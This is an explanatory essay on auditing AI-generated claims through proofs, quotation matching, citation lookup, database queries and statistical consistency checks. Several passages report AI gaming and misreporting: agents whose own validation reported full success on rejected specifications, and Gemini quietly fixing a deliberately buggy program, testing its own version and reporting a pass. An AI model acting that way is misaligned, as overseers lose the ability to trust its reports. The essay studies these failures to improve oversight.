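The source code that the theorem covers was correct before this repair, and a programmer who calls lean-zip "correct" may mean only that code. Someone who loses data by opening a malicious archive will probably mean the whole program. The proof still accomplished a lot. If the 105 million runs had been random draws from ordinary use, finding no fault in the proved code would have ruled out failure rates above about one in 35 million. The theorem rules out every failure of the property it states, provided that the compiler and runtime work.

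### Careless specifications

Lean-zip's main theorem fits on one line, but many programs need much longer specifications, which AI systems now also write. Philipp's agents wrote a formal description of an intermediate language used by Verus, a tool for proving Rust programs correct. Independent reviewers examined it six times and rejected it four times, although the agents' own validation program had reported complete success in every round. In the fourth round, a reviewer found that two programs split a specially written name in different ways, so a false result could pass both.

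The agents' tests had similar weaknesses. A reviewer made 18 small changes to a program that reads mathematical queries, and 15 of the altered versions still passed the agents' original tests. Three of those 15 could have led to false acceptances, including one that confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The agents then added 101 tests, which caught all 18 changes. These cases come from one project, so they don't give a general error rate for AI-written specifications. But they are a reason not to accept an AI system's own report that its specification is adequate.

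Dougherty and von Hippel, who work on using proofs to secure AI-written programs, argue that formal methods don't eliminate careless work. For example, a theorem that a translation preserves a program's behaviour may assume that the program always finishes, which may itself be in doubt.

They also gave an early version of Gemini a sorting program with a deliberate fault and asked for a test that would try it on many random inputs. Gemini wrote the test but also corrected the program, ran the test on its own version, and reported that the program had passed. They say that, similarly, a model that finds a program too complicated to verify may write a simpler one and prove that correct, although the bugs were in the complicated parts.

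Morrison avoided this problem by writing the program in the proof assistant's own language from the start, so the program in the theorem is the one that people compile and run. That isn't an option for the large amount of software already written in other languages. For that software, Dougherty and von Hippel recommend running the original and the formal version on the same inputs and comparing the results, so applying the proof to the original relies on tests.

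Dougherty and von Hippel's argument undermines the idea that a careless AI system becomes careful when it has to produce proofs. It isn't a reason to prefer tests to proofs. Someone who writes tests also has to decide what the program should do and can get it just as wrong, and the tests leave almost every input untried. Dougherty and von Hippel don't conclude that tests are better either, since they continue to work on verification.

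### Proofs about machines

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer raised a more basic objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had argued that nobody would read proofs about programs, but Fetzer thought such proofs had a limit even if everyone read them. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises. When a proof is about an abstract machine, its premises are true by definition, so it can be conclusive. But users run programs on physical machines. The claim that a particular chip behaves like the abstract machine is empirical, and only observation can support it, so a proof alone cannot guarantee what a running computer will do.

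Fetzer's argument is correct, and a memory fault called Rowhammer shows that it has practical consequences. Almost every model of a computer assumes that reading one part of memory does not change the rest. On some memory chips, rapidly and repeatedly reading the same row disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows and changes the data there. An attacker can use this to alter a program even if its proof contains no errors.

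Advocates of verification reasonably reply that engineers face the same limit everywhere. A calculation that a bridge will hold also relies on a model of steel, but it is still useful. Every program that runs on a machine relies on the same model of that machine, so billions of people test the model every day, whereas the company's billing code may have only a handful of users who would notice a fault. A proof removes most of the doubt about the code, though the existing doubt about the hardware remains.

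Engineers can also extend the proof from the source code down to the machine code, as the developers of Candle did. Dougherty and von Hippel point out that a theorem covering the compiler and the chip has to describe them, which makes its statement much longer, and people have to check that description. At some point the extra description may introduce more errors than it rules out.

One advantage of tests over proofs is that they run on the real machine. Donald Knuth warned readers about a program of his: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it." A proof about Bun's source code could easily have assumed that assertions always run, and would then have missed the reloading fault. A test of the release build on a project that used the feature would have found it.

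## What an exact quotation match establishes

The third of the five sentences about the lost payments needs the simplest check. It states that the database manual contains the sentence "Rows with equal keys may come back in any order." A text search can confirm this in a fraction of a second, and the search code is short enough for a programmer to read in full. But a reader who sees a quotation marked as verified may also believe whatever the AI system used it to support, which the search doesn't check.

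### The matching procedure

A quotation checker can work in five steps:

1. Identify the source from the citation, including the edition or the date.
2. Fetch a fixed version and record its *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the file, so that anyone can later confirm they have the same version.
3. *Normalise* the quotation and the source, which means removing differences that shouldn't count, such as line breaks and the style of quotation marks and hyphens.
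4. Search the normalised source for the normalised quotation.
5. Return the position of every match, or report that there is none.

Suppose the manual's sentence starts at the bottom of page 87 and breaks across two lines after "come". A search of the raw text would miss it, because the manual has a line break where the quotation has a space. Normalising turns the line break into a space, so the checker finds the sentence and returns page 87. A person can then read the surrounding text on that page.

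Even a search with no normalisation can mislead. The string "able to restore every payment" occurs inside "unable to restore every payment", so a careful checker accepts only matches that begin and end at word boundaries. The result also depends on the program that extracts text from the file. If a page has two columns and the extractor reads across both, the search can miss a sentence that is on the page or match a false one made by joining text from the two columns.

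### How much difference to ignore

A checker that ignores nothing will reject many correct quotations. Each rule that prevents this can also let wrong ones through:

| Rule | Correct quotation it saves | Wrong quotation it can accept |
|---|---|---|
| Treat line breaks as spaces | One that runs over two lines | Two neighbouring table cells quoted as one phrase |
| Ignore the style of quotation marks | One typed with straight marks instead of curly ones | Almost none |
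| Delete hyphens | "payments", where the source has "pay-ments" at the end of a line | "She resigned in May", for "She re-signed in May" |
| Ignore capitals | One that starts in the middle of a sentence | "the ban on turkey imports", for "the ban on Turkey imports" |
| Delete punctuation | One with a missing comma | "a loss of 15%", for "a loss of 1.5%" |
| Allow one wrong letter | One from a scan that has "tbe" for "the" | "The update is now safe", for "The update is not safe" |

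The rules near the bottom are much riskier than those near the top. One sensible compromise is to try the strictest search first, relax it one rule at a time, and report which rules the match needed. A person then has to look closely only at the quotations that needed a risky rule.

Quotations with ellipses are harder to check. The usual method is to split the quotation at each ellipsis and look for the pieces in order. The pieces could come from different chapters, so the checker should also limit how much text lies between them. But even a one-word limit can let through a quotation that reverses the source's meaning, as when "The committee does not recommend the drug" becomes "The committee does … recommend the drug".

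Scanned books and newspapers contain text-recognition errors, so a checker might tolerate a wrong letter, but showing a person the page image whenever the match isn't exact is safer. A translated quotation doesn't occur in the original. The checker can search a published translation, or search the original for the untranslated sentence, but someone who knows both languages still has to judge whether the translation is faithful. Web pages change, so a quotation that was correct in June may be missing in July. An archived copy shows whether the words were there in June, but not whether the publisher still stands by them, which a reader may want to know.

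A failed match is also weaker evidence of fabrication than it looks. In one case (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2025), a litigant attributed the sentence "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery" to a particular case. The judge found that the sentence wasn't in that case and could not find it in any other. Searching one document can settle whether it contains the words, if the text is accurate. Showing that nobody ever wrote them would require searching everything ever written, so a checker should report "not found in this source" and let people judge whether the quotation was fabricated.

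### What follows from a match

A match establishes that the string occurs in the version of the document the checker searched, apart from any differences the checker ignores. For the sentence about the manual, this is almost the whole claim, so if the checker used the right edition, nobody needs to audit the result further. But writers usually quote a sentence as evidence for something else rather than just to report that it exists.

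Suppose the AI system supports its fifth sentence, that the update of 3 March caused the fault, with a quotation from the company's own incident report: "the update of 3 March caused the loss of payments". The checker finds these words in the report, with every letter and space the same. The passage reads:

> At first we thought the 3 March update had caused the missing payments. The logs ruled this out, because the first payment went missing on 27 February.

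The quotation matches exactly, but the claim is still false. Better normalisation wouldn't help, because the quoted string is already correct. A reader who opened the report at the position the checker returned would see the problem within seconds, which is a good reason to return the position and display a few sentences on either side.

A match can also mislead if the document is not genuine. Anyone can put up a web page that looks like a manual, and an AI agent that can write to the folder where the checker looks for sources could create the document it quotes.

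The quoted words may also belong to someone other than the person named. A match in a newspaper interview shows that the newspaper printed the words, but only a recording or a witness can show that the interviewee said them. Judges often summarise an argument before rejecting it, so a sentence in a judgment may be the losing side's view.

Even a genuine sentence, correctly attributed and read in context, may not support the claim. The manual's sentence about rows explains how the billing program *could* have received payments in an unexpected order. It doesn't show that this happened or that it caused any payment to disappear. Whether it makes that explanation likely is a matter of interpretation. If a quotation contains a figure, a match shows that the source gives that figure, but checking whether the figure is correct requires other methods.

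Finally, a source may contain other passages that count against the claim. If page 90 of the manual explains that a default setting keeps rows in their original order, a reader will draw the wrong conclusion from the quotation on page 87, even though the quotation is accurate and nothing else on that page contradicts the claim. Finding such a passage means reading the rest of the manual, and possibly other documents.

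### GopherCite

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, separated the two questions unusually clearly. They built GopherCite, a version of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher that answered questions and quoted evidence for its answers. The system sent each question to Google Search and passed the resulting pages to the model. When the model began a quotation, the software let it produce only text that occurred word for word in one of those pages, so no one had to search the pages for the quotations afterwards. Without this constraint, an early version of the model quoted perfectly only about 75% of the time.

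Human raters then judged whether each answer was *plausible*, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and *supported*, meaning the quotation was enough to convince them the whole answer was true. Their judgements also served as training data. The best version gave answers that were both plausible and supported 80% of the time on a set of factual questions and 67% of the time on questions asking for an explanation. When the system declined to answer the roughly 30% of questions on which it was least confident, the figures for the rest rose to about 90% and 80%.

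The comparisons with simpler methods are more useful here than these headline rates, which come from a model that is now very old. On the explanation questions, the researchers also tested Gopher without the extra training but with the same constraint on quotations. Every quotation was genuine, yet raters found only 20.7% of the answers plausible and supported. On the factual questions, the researchers took correct answers written by people and attached different passages from the right Wikipedia article. The pass rate was 83.5% with the paragraph a person had chosen as evidence, 19.1% with the article's first sentence, and 3.5% with a random sentence. The answers were the same and all the passages really occurred in the article, so the differences come from how well the passages supported the answers.

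An answer can also be supported by its quotation and still be false. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters considered 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered that they burn them, and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

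The researchers point out that requiring a quotation can push a system towards false answers. Hardly anyone has written that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so a system that must quote something has little to quote for the true answer. Some other true claims can't be supported by a short quotation either. To support "No US President was ever an AI researcher", a system would have to go through the occupations of every president. The researchers also warn that a quotation can be cherry-picked, for example from a study that later studies failed to replicate, and suggest having a second AI system look for quotations against the claim.

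### Verified quotations in debate

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this suggestion two years later in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They gave two copies of a language model a science-fiction story and a question about it with two possible answers. Each copy argued for a different answer over three rounds, and then a judge who hadn't read the story chose one of the answers.

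The debaters could quote the story. A program compared each quotation with the text, after deleting punctuation and ignoring capitalization, and marked exact matches as verified. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. Deleting punctuation is one of the riskier rules in the table above because it can hide a misplaced decimal point, but such an error matters less in a story than in a financial report.

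Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the answers. Their accuracy was 78% after *consultancy*, in which a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question it. When a language model was the judge, accuracy was 76% with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% with neither.

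The same quotation checker ran in both debates and consultancies, so it can't explain the difference between them. The researchers read the transcripts of all 161 wrong decisions by human judges in the main test. In 74% of the wrong decisions after a consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was arguing for the wrong answer. These consultants often quoted real passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided the ones that refuted it. A judge who asked for contrary evidence and got none couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or none existed. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote the missing passage.

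Verified quotations still helped. When Khan and colleagues gave the language-model judge only the arguments, its accuracy fell in both arrangements, because a model defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. When they gave it only the quotations, its accuracy was higher than with arguments and quotations together. However, language-model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite being told not to, so a correct verdict from the checker is useful only if the judge takes it into account.

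In a debate, a judge still has to weigh the quotations after the mechanical check, so the check isn't the last step in the audit. Debate also depends on the opponent finding the right passage. In 67% of the wrong decisions after a debate, the model defending the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly, and in 26% the correct answer was hard to show with quotations at all. The debates were about short stories of a few thousand words, which both debaters could read in full. The researchers leave open whether the method would work for a scientific question, where the contrary passage could be in any of thousands of papers.

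### References to works that don't exist

Outside such experiments, AI systems often cite works without any program checking that those works exist. Looking up a reference is much like matching a quotation, except that the checker compares the work's title, authors, year and venue with a catalogue.

Invented references are becoming more common in research papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in the *Lancet* that found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained one. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026, roughly a tenfold increase in three years. A second study estimated that papers in four large collections contained about 147,000 hallucinated references in 2025.

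Rates seem to be higher in computer science. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found about 300 papers with such references among 17,842 from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, or 1.7%. The company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and confirmed 100 hallucinated references in 53 of them, about 1%. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which analyses these references, notes that three to five expert reviewers had read each paper and missed them. GPTZero sells detection tools, so it benefits from finding a problem, though its staff checked each reference by hand.

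These are shares of papers, and the share of references is far smaller. If each NeurIPS paper had 40 references, about one reference in 1,900 would be among the 100 invented ones. A reviewer who looked up a few would almost certainly miss them, but a program can look up every reference.

Lookup has the same trade-off as quotation matching. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, started from 464 references that a program had flagged as suspicious and could confirm only 30 as hallucinated. The study was deliberately cautious, so some of the others may be invented too, but a journal that rejected papers based only on the program's flags would probably reject many honest ones. One of the 30 combined the title and venue of a real paper with a list of well-known researchers who had not written it. A checker that compared only titles would have accepted it.

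### Real sources that don't support the sentence

Most public evidence about misused sources comes from court filings, because opposing lawyers have a strong reason to read every citation. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a database of decisions about filings that relied on hallucinated material. According to Vaquill, it listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were in the United States. Nobody knows how many filings contain unnoticed errors, so these counts don't give an error rate.

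The database counts invented cases, false quotations and misrepresented cases separately. For *Mata v. Avianca*, the well-known 2023 case of lawyers who used ChatGPT for research, it lists ten invented cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. A program with access to the case law could have caught the invented cases and the false quotation, but not the misrepresented cases. Social Science Space reports that invented citations were the most common error in such cases up to mid-December 2025, and that misrepresented precedents were also common.

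The proportions vary a lot between filings. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief didn't exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review without checking the citations himself, and the court entered judgment against his client. Looking up the 60 case names would have exposed all 14. In a Colorado tax case, some of the citations gave the right details of real cases but misstated what the courts had decided. National Law Review's *When the Robot Lies* notes that one description was the opposite of the actual outcome, and that such errors are found only by reading the opinion.

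Much less is known about how often real citations fail in this way than about how often references are invented. A program can narrow millions of references down to those that look invented, but finding a citation that doesn't support its sentence requires reading both the sentence and the source. The most relevant figure comes from a 2025 study of legal research tools that retrieve real documents before they answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that these tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. That range covers all hallucinations, not just real citations that fail to support a sentence. Still, a tool that works from a database of real cases has less opportunity to invent one, so misread cases probably account for a good part of the errors.

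The two rates can't be added or compared directly, because one is a share of papers and the other is a share of answers. A publisher that looked up every reference could nearly eliminate invented ones without changing the number of unsupported sentences.

The Delaware case *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026) describes a brief that contained invented quotations and false statements of law after a lawyer's team had revised it with an AI tool. When the other side objected, the lawyers filed a corrected version the next day. They had deleted the quotation marks around the false statements but kept the statements. For example, the new version still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for a principle about the financial interests of company fiduciaries. *Perconti* is a real case, but it doesn't contain that principle. The lawyers still insisted that their authorities "are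 real" and "support the arguments advanced". In November the court sanctioned the partner who had signed the brief but not his firm, according to Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026).

A quotation checker would have flagged the original brief because the words in quotation marks weren't in the cases. It could not have checked those passages in the corrected brief because, without quotation marks, there was no string to search for. A lookup of *Perconti* would have succeeded.

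## Checking figures by querying a database or recomputing them

Checking a figure usually means computing it again. The fourth sentence in the billing example, "The fault affected 1,284 customers", can be checked this way because the company keeps records of its payments. A database can return the count in well under a second, but deciding what to count takes longer because the sentence doesn't define "affected" or "customers".

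### From a sentence to a verdict

The check has five steps:

1. Extract the quantity. Here it is a count of customers affected by the fault. The sentence gives no period, so the checker has to take one from elsewhere in the AI system's answer, say 27 February to 9 March.
2. Choose the table. Suppose the company has one called `lost_payments`, with a row for each lost payment and columns for the account and the time.
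3. Write the query.
4. Run it.
5. Compare the result with the claim, within a stated tolerance. An exact count allows no difference. For "about 1,300 customers", the checker might accept any count that rounds to 1,300, which means 1,250 to 1,349.

In SQL, the standard language for databases, the query could be:

```
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT account_id)
FROM lost_payments
WHERE paid_at >= '2026-02-27' AND paid_at < '2026-03-10'
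```

The query counts each account once, however many payments it lost, and includes all of 9 March. If the database returns 1,284, the figure in the claim, the checker accepts the claim.

However, some people may have two accounts, and others may not have used theirs for months. Each reading of "customers" needs a different query:

| Meaning of "customers" | What the query counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
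| Accounts | Accounts that lost a payment | 1,284 |
| People | Holders of those accounts | 1,131 |
| Active users | Holders who logged in during the past 90 days | 946 |

All three queries run without an error. A database rejects a misspelt column name, but a query that counts accounts will still run when the reader wants to count people. If the AI system got its figure from the first query, rerunning it will confirm the figure every time. Someone has to decide what "customers" means before seeing which definition gives 1,284.

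Descriptions of change can also be ambiguous. If the share of complaints the company answers within a day goes from 40% to 46%, it has risen by 6 percentage points, or by 15%, because 6 is 15% of 40. A checker that confuses the two will reject a correct sentence or accept a wrong one. The number of complaints answered within a day may also have fallen while the share rose. If total complaints dropped from 1,000 to 800, the number answered within a day fell from 400 to 368.

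### Errors that still return a number

Even when everyone agrees on what a sentence means, the query can compute something else:

| Error | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denominator | Dividing the affected accounts by all accounts ever opened, instead of those open in March | The share is too small |
| Duplicated rows after a join | Combining lost payments with complaints, then adding up the payments | A £50 payment with three complaints counts as £150 |
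| Missing values | Selecting payments whose status is not "refunded" | SQL also leaves out payments with no status |
| Date boundary | Selecting times between 1 March and 31 March | The database takes 31 March to mean midnight at the start of that day and drops the rest of it |
| Units | Treating amounts in pence as pounds | The total is 100 times too large |
| Rounding | Rounding 2.45 to 2.5, and then to 3 | The correct whole number is 2 |

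A reader who sees only the final number will notice some of these errors, such as a total that is 100 times too large, but will probably miss others, such as a monthly count that leaves out one day.

### Different queries with the same result

One way to test a query is to compare its results with those of a trusted query. Researchers use this method in *text-to-SQL benchmarks*, which test whether an AI system can turn a question into a database query. Each item has a question, a database and a reference query written by a person. The system's query counts as correct if it returns the same result as the reference query.

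Two queries with different meanings can happen to return the same result on a particular database. Counting accounts and counting people give the same number in a small test database where everyone has one account, but not in the company's real one. *ETM* (2024) gives a simpler example, in which `count(dog_id)` and `count(*)` agree on a table of dogs unless a dog has no ID, because `count(dog_id)` skips missing values.

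In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is on Spider, a widely used benchmark. The reference queries for 688 pairs of different questions returned identical results on the benchmark's own database. When they ran the pairs on many other databases with the same tables but different contents, only 3 pairs still returned identical results on every database. They also made small changes to reference queries, such as reversing a comparison or removing a condition. Of 832 changed queries that gave a different result on at least one of the databases, a check against the original database alone would have accepted 7%.

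*Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (2020) proposed comparing queries on many databases, which catches many wrong queries. But this stricter method also makes mistakes. Two SQL experts judged the answers of two AI models without knowing how either method had scored them. They considered 17.7% and 15.1% of the answers that passed on every database to be wrong, and only 36.8% and 36.3% of those that failed on at least one. A good answer can fail because the question is vague, because the artificial data contains values no real database would have, or because the reference query is faulty. Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the 508 questions in their main test have a faulty reference query.

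The choice of scoring method can matter in practice. The researchers set the same two models to decline uncertain questions so that, when scored against the single database, they would answer at most 10% of all questions wrongly. The experts put the real rates at 20.0% and 17.2%.

### Audits of the reference queries

Several research groups have checked the reference queries. In the most thorough audit, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent examined each item by running test queries, and human experts then decided which of its objections were right. The researchers also searched for similar errors elsewhere and included errors from an earlier audit. They found errors in 263 of 498 items (52.8%) from BIRD, another leading benchmark, and in 76 of 121 (62.8%) from Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder successor to Spider.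 A companion paper, *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, gives 66.1% for Spider 2.0-Snow, which would be 80 items instead of 76. This small gap suggests that whether some items contain errors is a matter of judgement.

Many of the errors are kinds listed in the table above. Four Spider 2.0-Snow queries leave out almost all of the last day of a period, and four others count duplicated rows. A BIRD query for the percentage by which one speed exceeded another divides by the wrong speed, so for speeds of 50 and 40 it would return 20% instead of 25%. Other errors come from not knowing the subject. Three BIRD items treat "K-12", the American term for kindergarten to grade 12, as if it meant grades 1 to 12, so their queries include kindergarten pupils that the questions exclude. More than half of the faulty items in each benchmark involve a misunderstanding of the data or of how the tables are organised.

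Other audits of BIRD found different error rates. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, checked 200 random items by hand and judged 68 (34%) wrong. Of those 68 errors, 47 remained in the corrected edition that BIRD's developers had released in November 2025 after an expert review. Using an automatic method that combines the answers of several AI models, the same researchers estimated error rates of about 37% for BIRD and 27% for Spider. In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026), reviewers judged 23 to 27 of 106 reference queries about financial data to be faulty. One returns the youngest person in answer to a question about the oldest. Rates in the audits that Zhou and colleagues list range from 7% to over 50%, which they attribute to different methods and definitions of an error. The audit that found 52.8%, for example, also counts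 ambiguous questions.

These errors affect which systems appear to be best. Jin and colleagues took 100 BIRD items, corrected the 48 that needed it, and tested 16 AI systems on both versions. Systems moved by up to nine places in the ranking. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. CHESS had often been right when the reference query was wrong, for example when the reference query left out DISTINCT and counted duplicates. With only 100 items, each score has a margin of error of roughly eight to ten percentage points, so the corrected order is uncertain too. Zhou and colleagues also cannot reliably separate the top system from the next 20 on BIRD's full development set.

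The audits matter beyond benchmarks because people wrote these queries, and BIRD's also went through double-blind annotation and expert review. If a third or more of BIRD's items are still faulty, nobody should assume that a query matches a sentence just because a competent person wrote it. The company's own analysts would probably do better because they know what their tables contain, whereas BIRD's annotators worked with data from 37 fields.

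### Programs that check claims against tables

*Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (Jo, Trummer and colleagues, 2018) describes AggChecker, a program that automatically checks figures in newspaper articles and similar texts against a database and marks doubtful ones much as a spelling checker marks words. The program looks for words in the article that match names and values in the database, and combines them into possible queries, often tens of thousands for one article. It then estimates how likely each query is to be what the article's author meant. If the most likely query's result rounds to the figure in the text, the program accepts the claim. It allows rounding to any number of significant digits, so a result of 1,284 would support "1,300" or "1,000".

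The estimate depends partly on the claimed figure. One test article, about suspensions in American football, says that one lifetime ban was for gambling. Based on the wording and the article's other claims, AggChecker at first favored a query that counts *all* gambling suspensions, which returns 5. It then switched to the query for lifetime bans because that returns 1, which matches the article. Favoring a match is sensible when most published figures are right, and here it led to the correct query. But if the author had wrongly written "five", the first query would have matched, and the program would probably have accepted the error.

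For this reason AggChecker shows people its proposed queries and lets them choose. Jo and colleagues tested the program on 53 articles with 392 claims and found errors in about a third of the articles. In a separate study, eight people, seven of them computer science majors, checked six articles, partly with AggChecker and partly by writing SQL:

| | AggChecker | Writing SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong claims found | 100% | 30% |
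| Share of flagged claims that were really wrong | 91.4% | 56.7% |

They also worked about six times as fast with AggChecker. The six articles contained only three wrong claims, so the first row is weak evidence. Users accepted the first query the program proposed for 44.5% of claims, picked another from its top ten for 42.7%, and had to build the query themselves for the remaining 12.8%. Language models have improved a lot since 2018 and would probably propose better queries, but a person would still have to decide whether the query matches the meaning of the sentence.

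*Scrutinizer* (2020) applies a similar method to reports hundreds of pages long, including those of the International Energy Agency, whose claims often need long calculations. The program suggests parts of a query, experts confirm or correct them, and it learns from the corrections. According to *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), this cut checking time by more than half, which means the experts still did a good part of the work.

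*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) avoids guessing the query by having the AI system link each figure to a record as it writes. In the paper's example, the World Bank's database records economic growth in the Philippines in 2024 as 5.69201612823412%. The AI system writes a number with the record's identifier attached, and a separate program compares the number with the record before the reader sees the answer. Only numbers that pass get a mark, which the AI system can't produce itself. A number with no identifier stays unmarked.

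The program can require exact equality, or it can allow rounding, equivalent units such as thousands, or a margin for words like "about". An exact rule flags "5.69%", which most readers would consider correct. A rule that rounds both figures to whole numbers before comparing them also accepts "6.4%", because 6.4 and 5.69 both round to 6.

The rules don't cover the words around the number either. In Solatorio's example, the AI system wrote that growth "is projected to be" 5.69%, although nothing in the record describes the figure as a projection. If the system attached the same identifier to a sentence about unemployment, "5.7%" could still get a mark. Solatorio proves that the program follows its rules but reports no accuracy measurements. He also warns that readers may take the mark to cover the whole sentence.

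### Recomputing from published numbers

Often a reader has the published results but not the data. Some errors are still detectable because the published numbers have to fit together.

A program called statcheck checks statistical tests, mostly in psychology papers, by recomputing their p-values. Papers usually report a test statistic, the *degrees of freedom* (a number related to the sample size) and a *p-value*, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. The first two numbers determine the p-value. For instance, a paper might report t(28) = 1.90, p = .03, where 28 is the degrees of freedom. Statcheck finds this text, computes a p-value of about .068, and flags the result. The difference matters because researchers conventionally call a result significant if p is below .05.

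Michèle Nuijten and colleagues (2016), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values from eight journals. About half of the papers that used significance tests had at least one p-value that didn't match its test statistic and degrees of freedom. In one paper in eight, the discrepancy could have changed whether a result was significant.

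Statcheck can flag results that are correct. The p-value of .068 counts large effects in either direction. If the researchers had decided beforehand to count only effects in the direction they predicted, the correct value would be half that, .034, and the paper's .03 would be right. Researchers who run several tests often adjust their p-values upwards, and statcheck can flag these too. The psychologist Thomas Schmidt argued that such false alarms, together with results that statcheck can't read because of their format, make the program unreliable. In a later validation study, Nuijten and colleagues put its accuracy at 96.2% to 99.9%, depending on the settings. That range covers only the results statcheck could read, so it doesn't address Schmidt's criticism about the ones it misses.

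The dispute had become heated in 2016, when statcheck reports on about 50,000 papers appeared on PubPeer, a website for comments on research. The German Psychological Society objected that authors had no chance to respond before the reports were posted. A flag in a private check takes an author a few minutes to deal with, but a public flag can look like an accusation, so the same rate of false alarms matters much more when the results are public.

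The GRIM test needs even less information. If 25 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, their total is a whole number, so the average must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04. It can be 3.44 or 3.48, but not 3.46. With 100 or more people, every two-decimal average is possible, so the test can't detect errors at that precision.

Nick Brown and James Heathers (2017), who devised the test, looked at 260 psychology articles and could apply it to 71. In 36 of these, at least one average was impossible as reported. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received it for nine. All nine articles contained at least one reporting error. This is good evidence that the test usually flags real problems, although authors who share their data may differ from those who don't. An impossible average can also have an innocent cause. If one of the 25 people skipped the question, the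 other 24 answers could total 83, which gives an average of 3.46 after rounding.

Passing either test is weak evidence that a result is right. A consistent p-value only shows that three numbers agree with each other, and anyone who invents a test statistic, including an AI system, can calculate a p-value to match. These programs are more useful for finding claims that need another look than for finishing an audit.

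### When the record is wrong

Even a perfect query shows only what the database contains. Solatorio says the same of Proof-Carrying Numbers, which guarantees that a figure matches the chosen source but not that the source is true. The argument for stopping at a mechanical check therefore depends on its third premise, that the data is authentic and current.

The United Kingdom's Covid-19 figures show how this premise can fail. In October 2020 Public Health England announced that the daily totals had left out 15,841 cases from 25 September to 2 October. Laboratories had reported the cases, but the agency had moved the results through an old spreadsheet format that holds only about 65,000 rows, and the rows beyond that limit never reached the national figures. If an AI system had added up the cases for those days from the official database before the announcement, its total would have been 15,841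 too low, even if the query had the right dates, no duplicates and no missing values. Rerunning the query or having an expert read it would not have exposed the problem.

The meaning of a record can also change. Until August 2020, England's count of Covid-19 deaths included anyone who had died at any time after testing positive. The agency then limited the main count to deaths within 28 days of a positive test, and the UK total fell from 46,706 to 41,329. A query for total deaths would have returned a different number after the change, although the same people had died. An auditor who keeps the date of the data and the definition of each column can explain such a difference. Finding the missing cases would have required comparing the national figures with the laboratories' own totals.

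## Which claims can be reduced to a mechanical check

The AI system's first four sentences about the lost payments each suited a particular checker. Many claims don't come with an obvious one. Three conditions decide whether a mechanical check can settle a claim:

1. Its truth depends on a relation that a program can compute, or on a proof or certificate that a program can check.
2. The records that the check needs exist, and the checker has access to them.
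3. Inspecting the specification is easier than verifying the claim directly.

A claim that fails one of these conditions may still be true, and people may be able to find out whether it is, but they can't leave the last step of the audit to a program.

### Hard cases for the three conditions

"Can compute" has to mean "can compute within the time available." Chess has fixed rules and finitely many positions, so a program could in principle work out whether White can force a win, but no existing computer could finish the computation. A proof can make a claim checkable even when no general method can decide claims of that kind. No program can solve the halting problem in general, but if someone proves that one particular program stops, a kernel can check the proof, so the claim about that program meets the condition.

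Claims in ordinary language are harder to reduce to a mechanical check. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system that translates written rules into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. After finding ambiguities and inconsistencies in the existing benchmarks, the researchers removed 48.43% of the data. Their system reached 96.4% and 100% accuracy on two strictly filtered datasets. On driving law, the main obstacle was missing vocabulary. For instance, a rule about keeping a reasonable distance would need a basic fact called "reasonable distance". A sensor can measure the distance in metres, but someone has to choose how many metres are reasonable, and the check then shows only whether the driver kept that distance.

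The records needed to check a claim may exist but be inaccessible. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of bugs that had made Claude's answers worse. Willison (2025) quotes the company's admission that privacy controls limited engineers' access to users' conversations, including those they needed to reproduce the bugs. A claim about those conversations could therefore be checkable only by someone with access to them.

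A person inspecting an invoice can see at a glance that its logo is upside down. Defining "upside down" for a program would take far longer, and someone would then have to audit the definition. Fermat's Last Theorem is the opposite case because its statement is short but its proof is very long.

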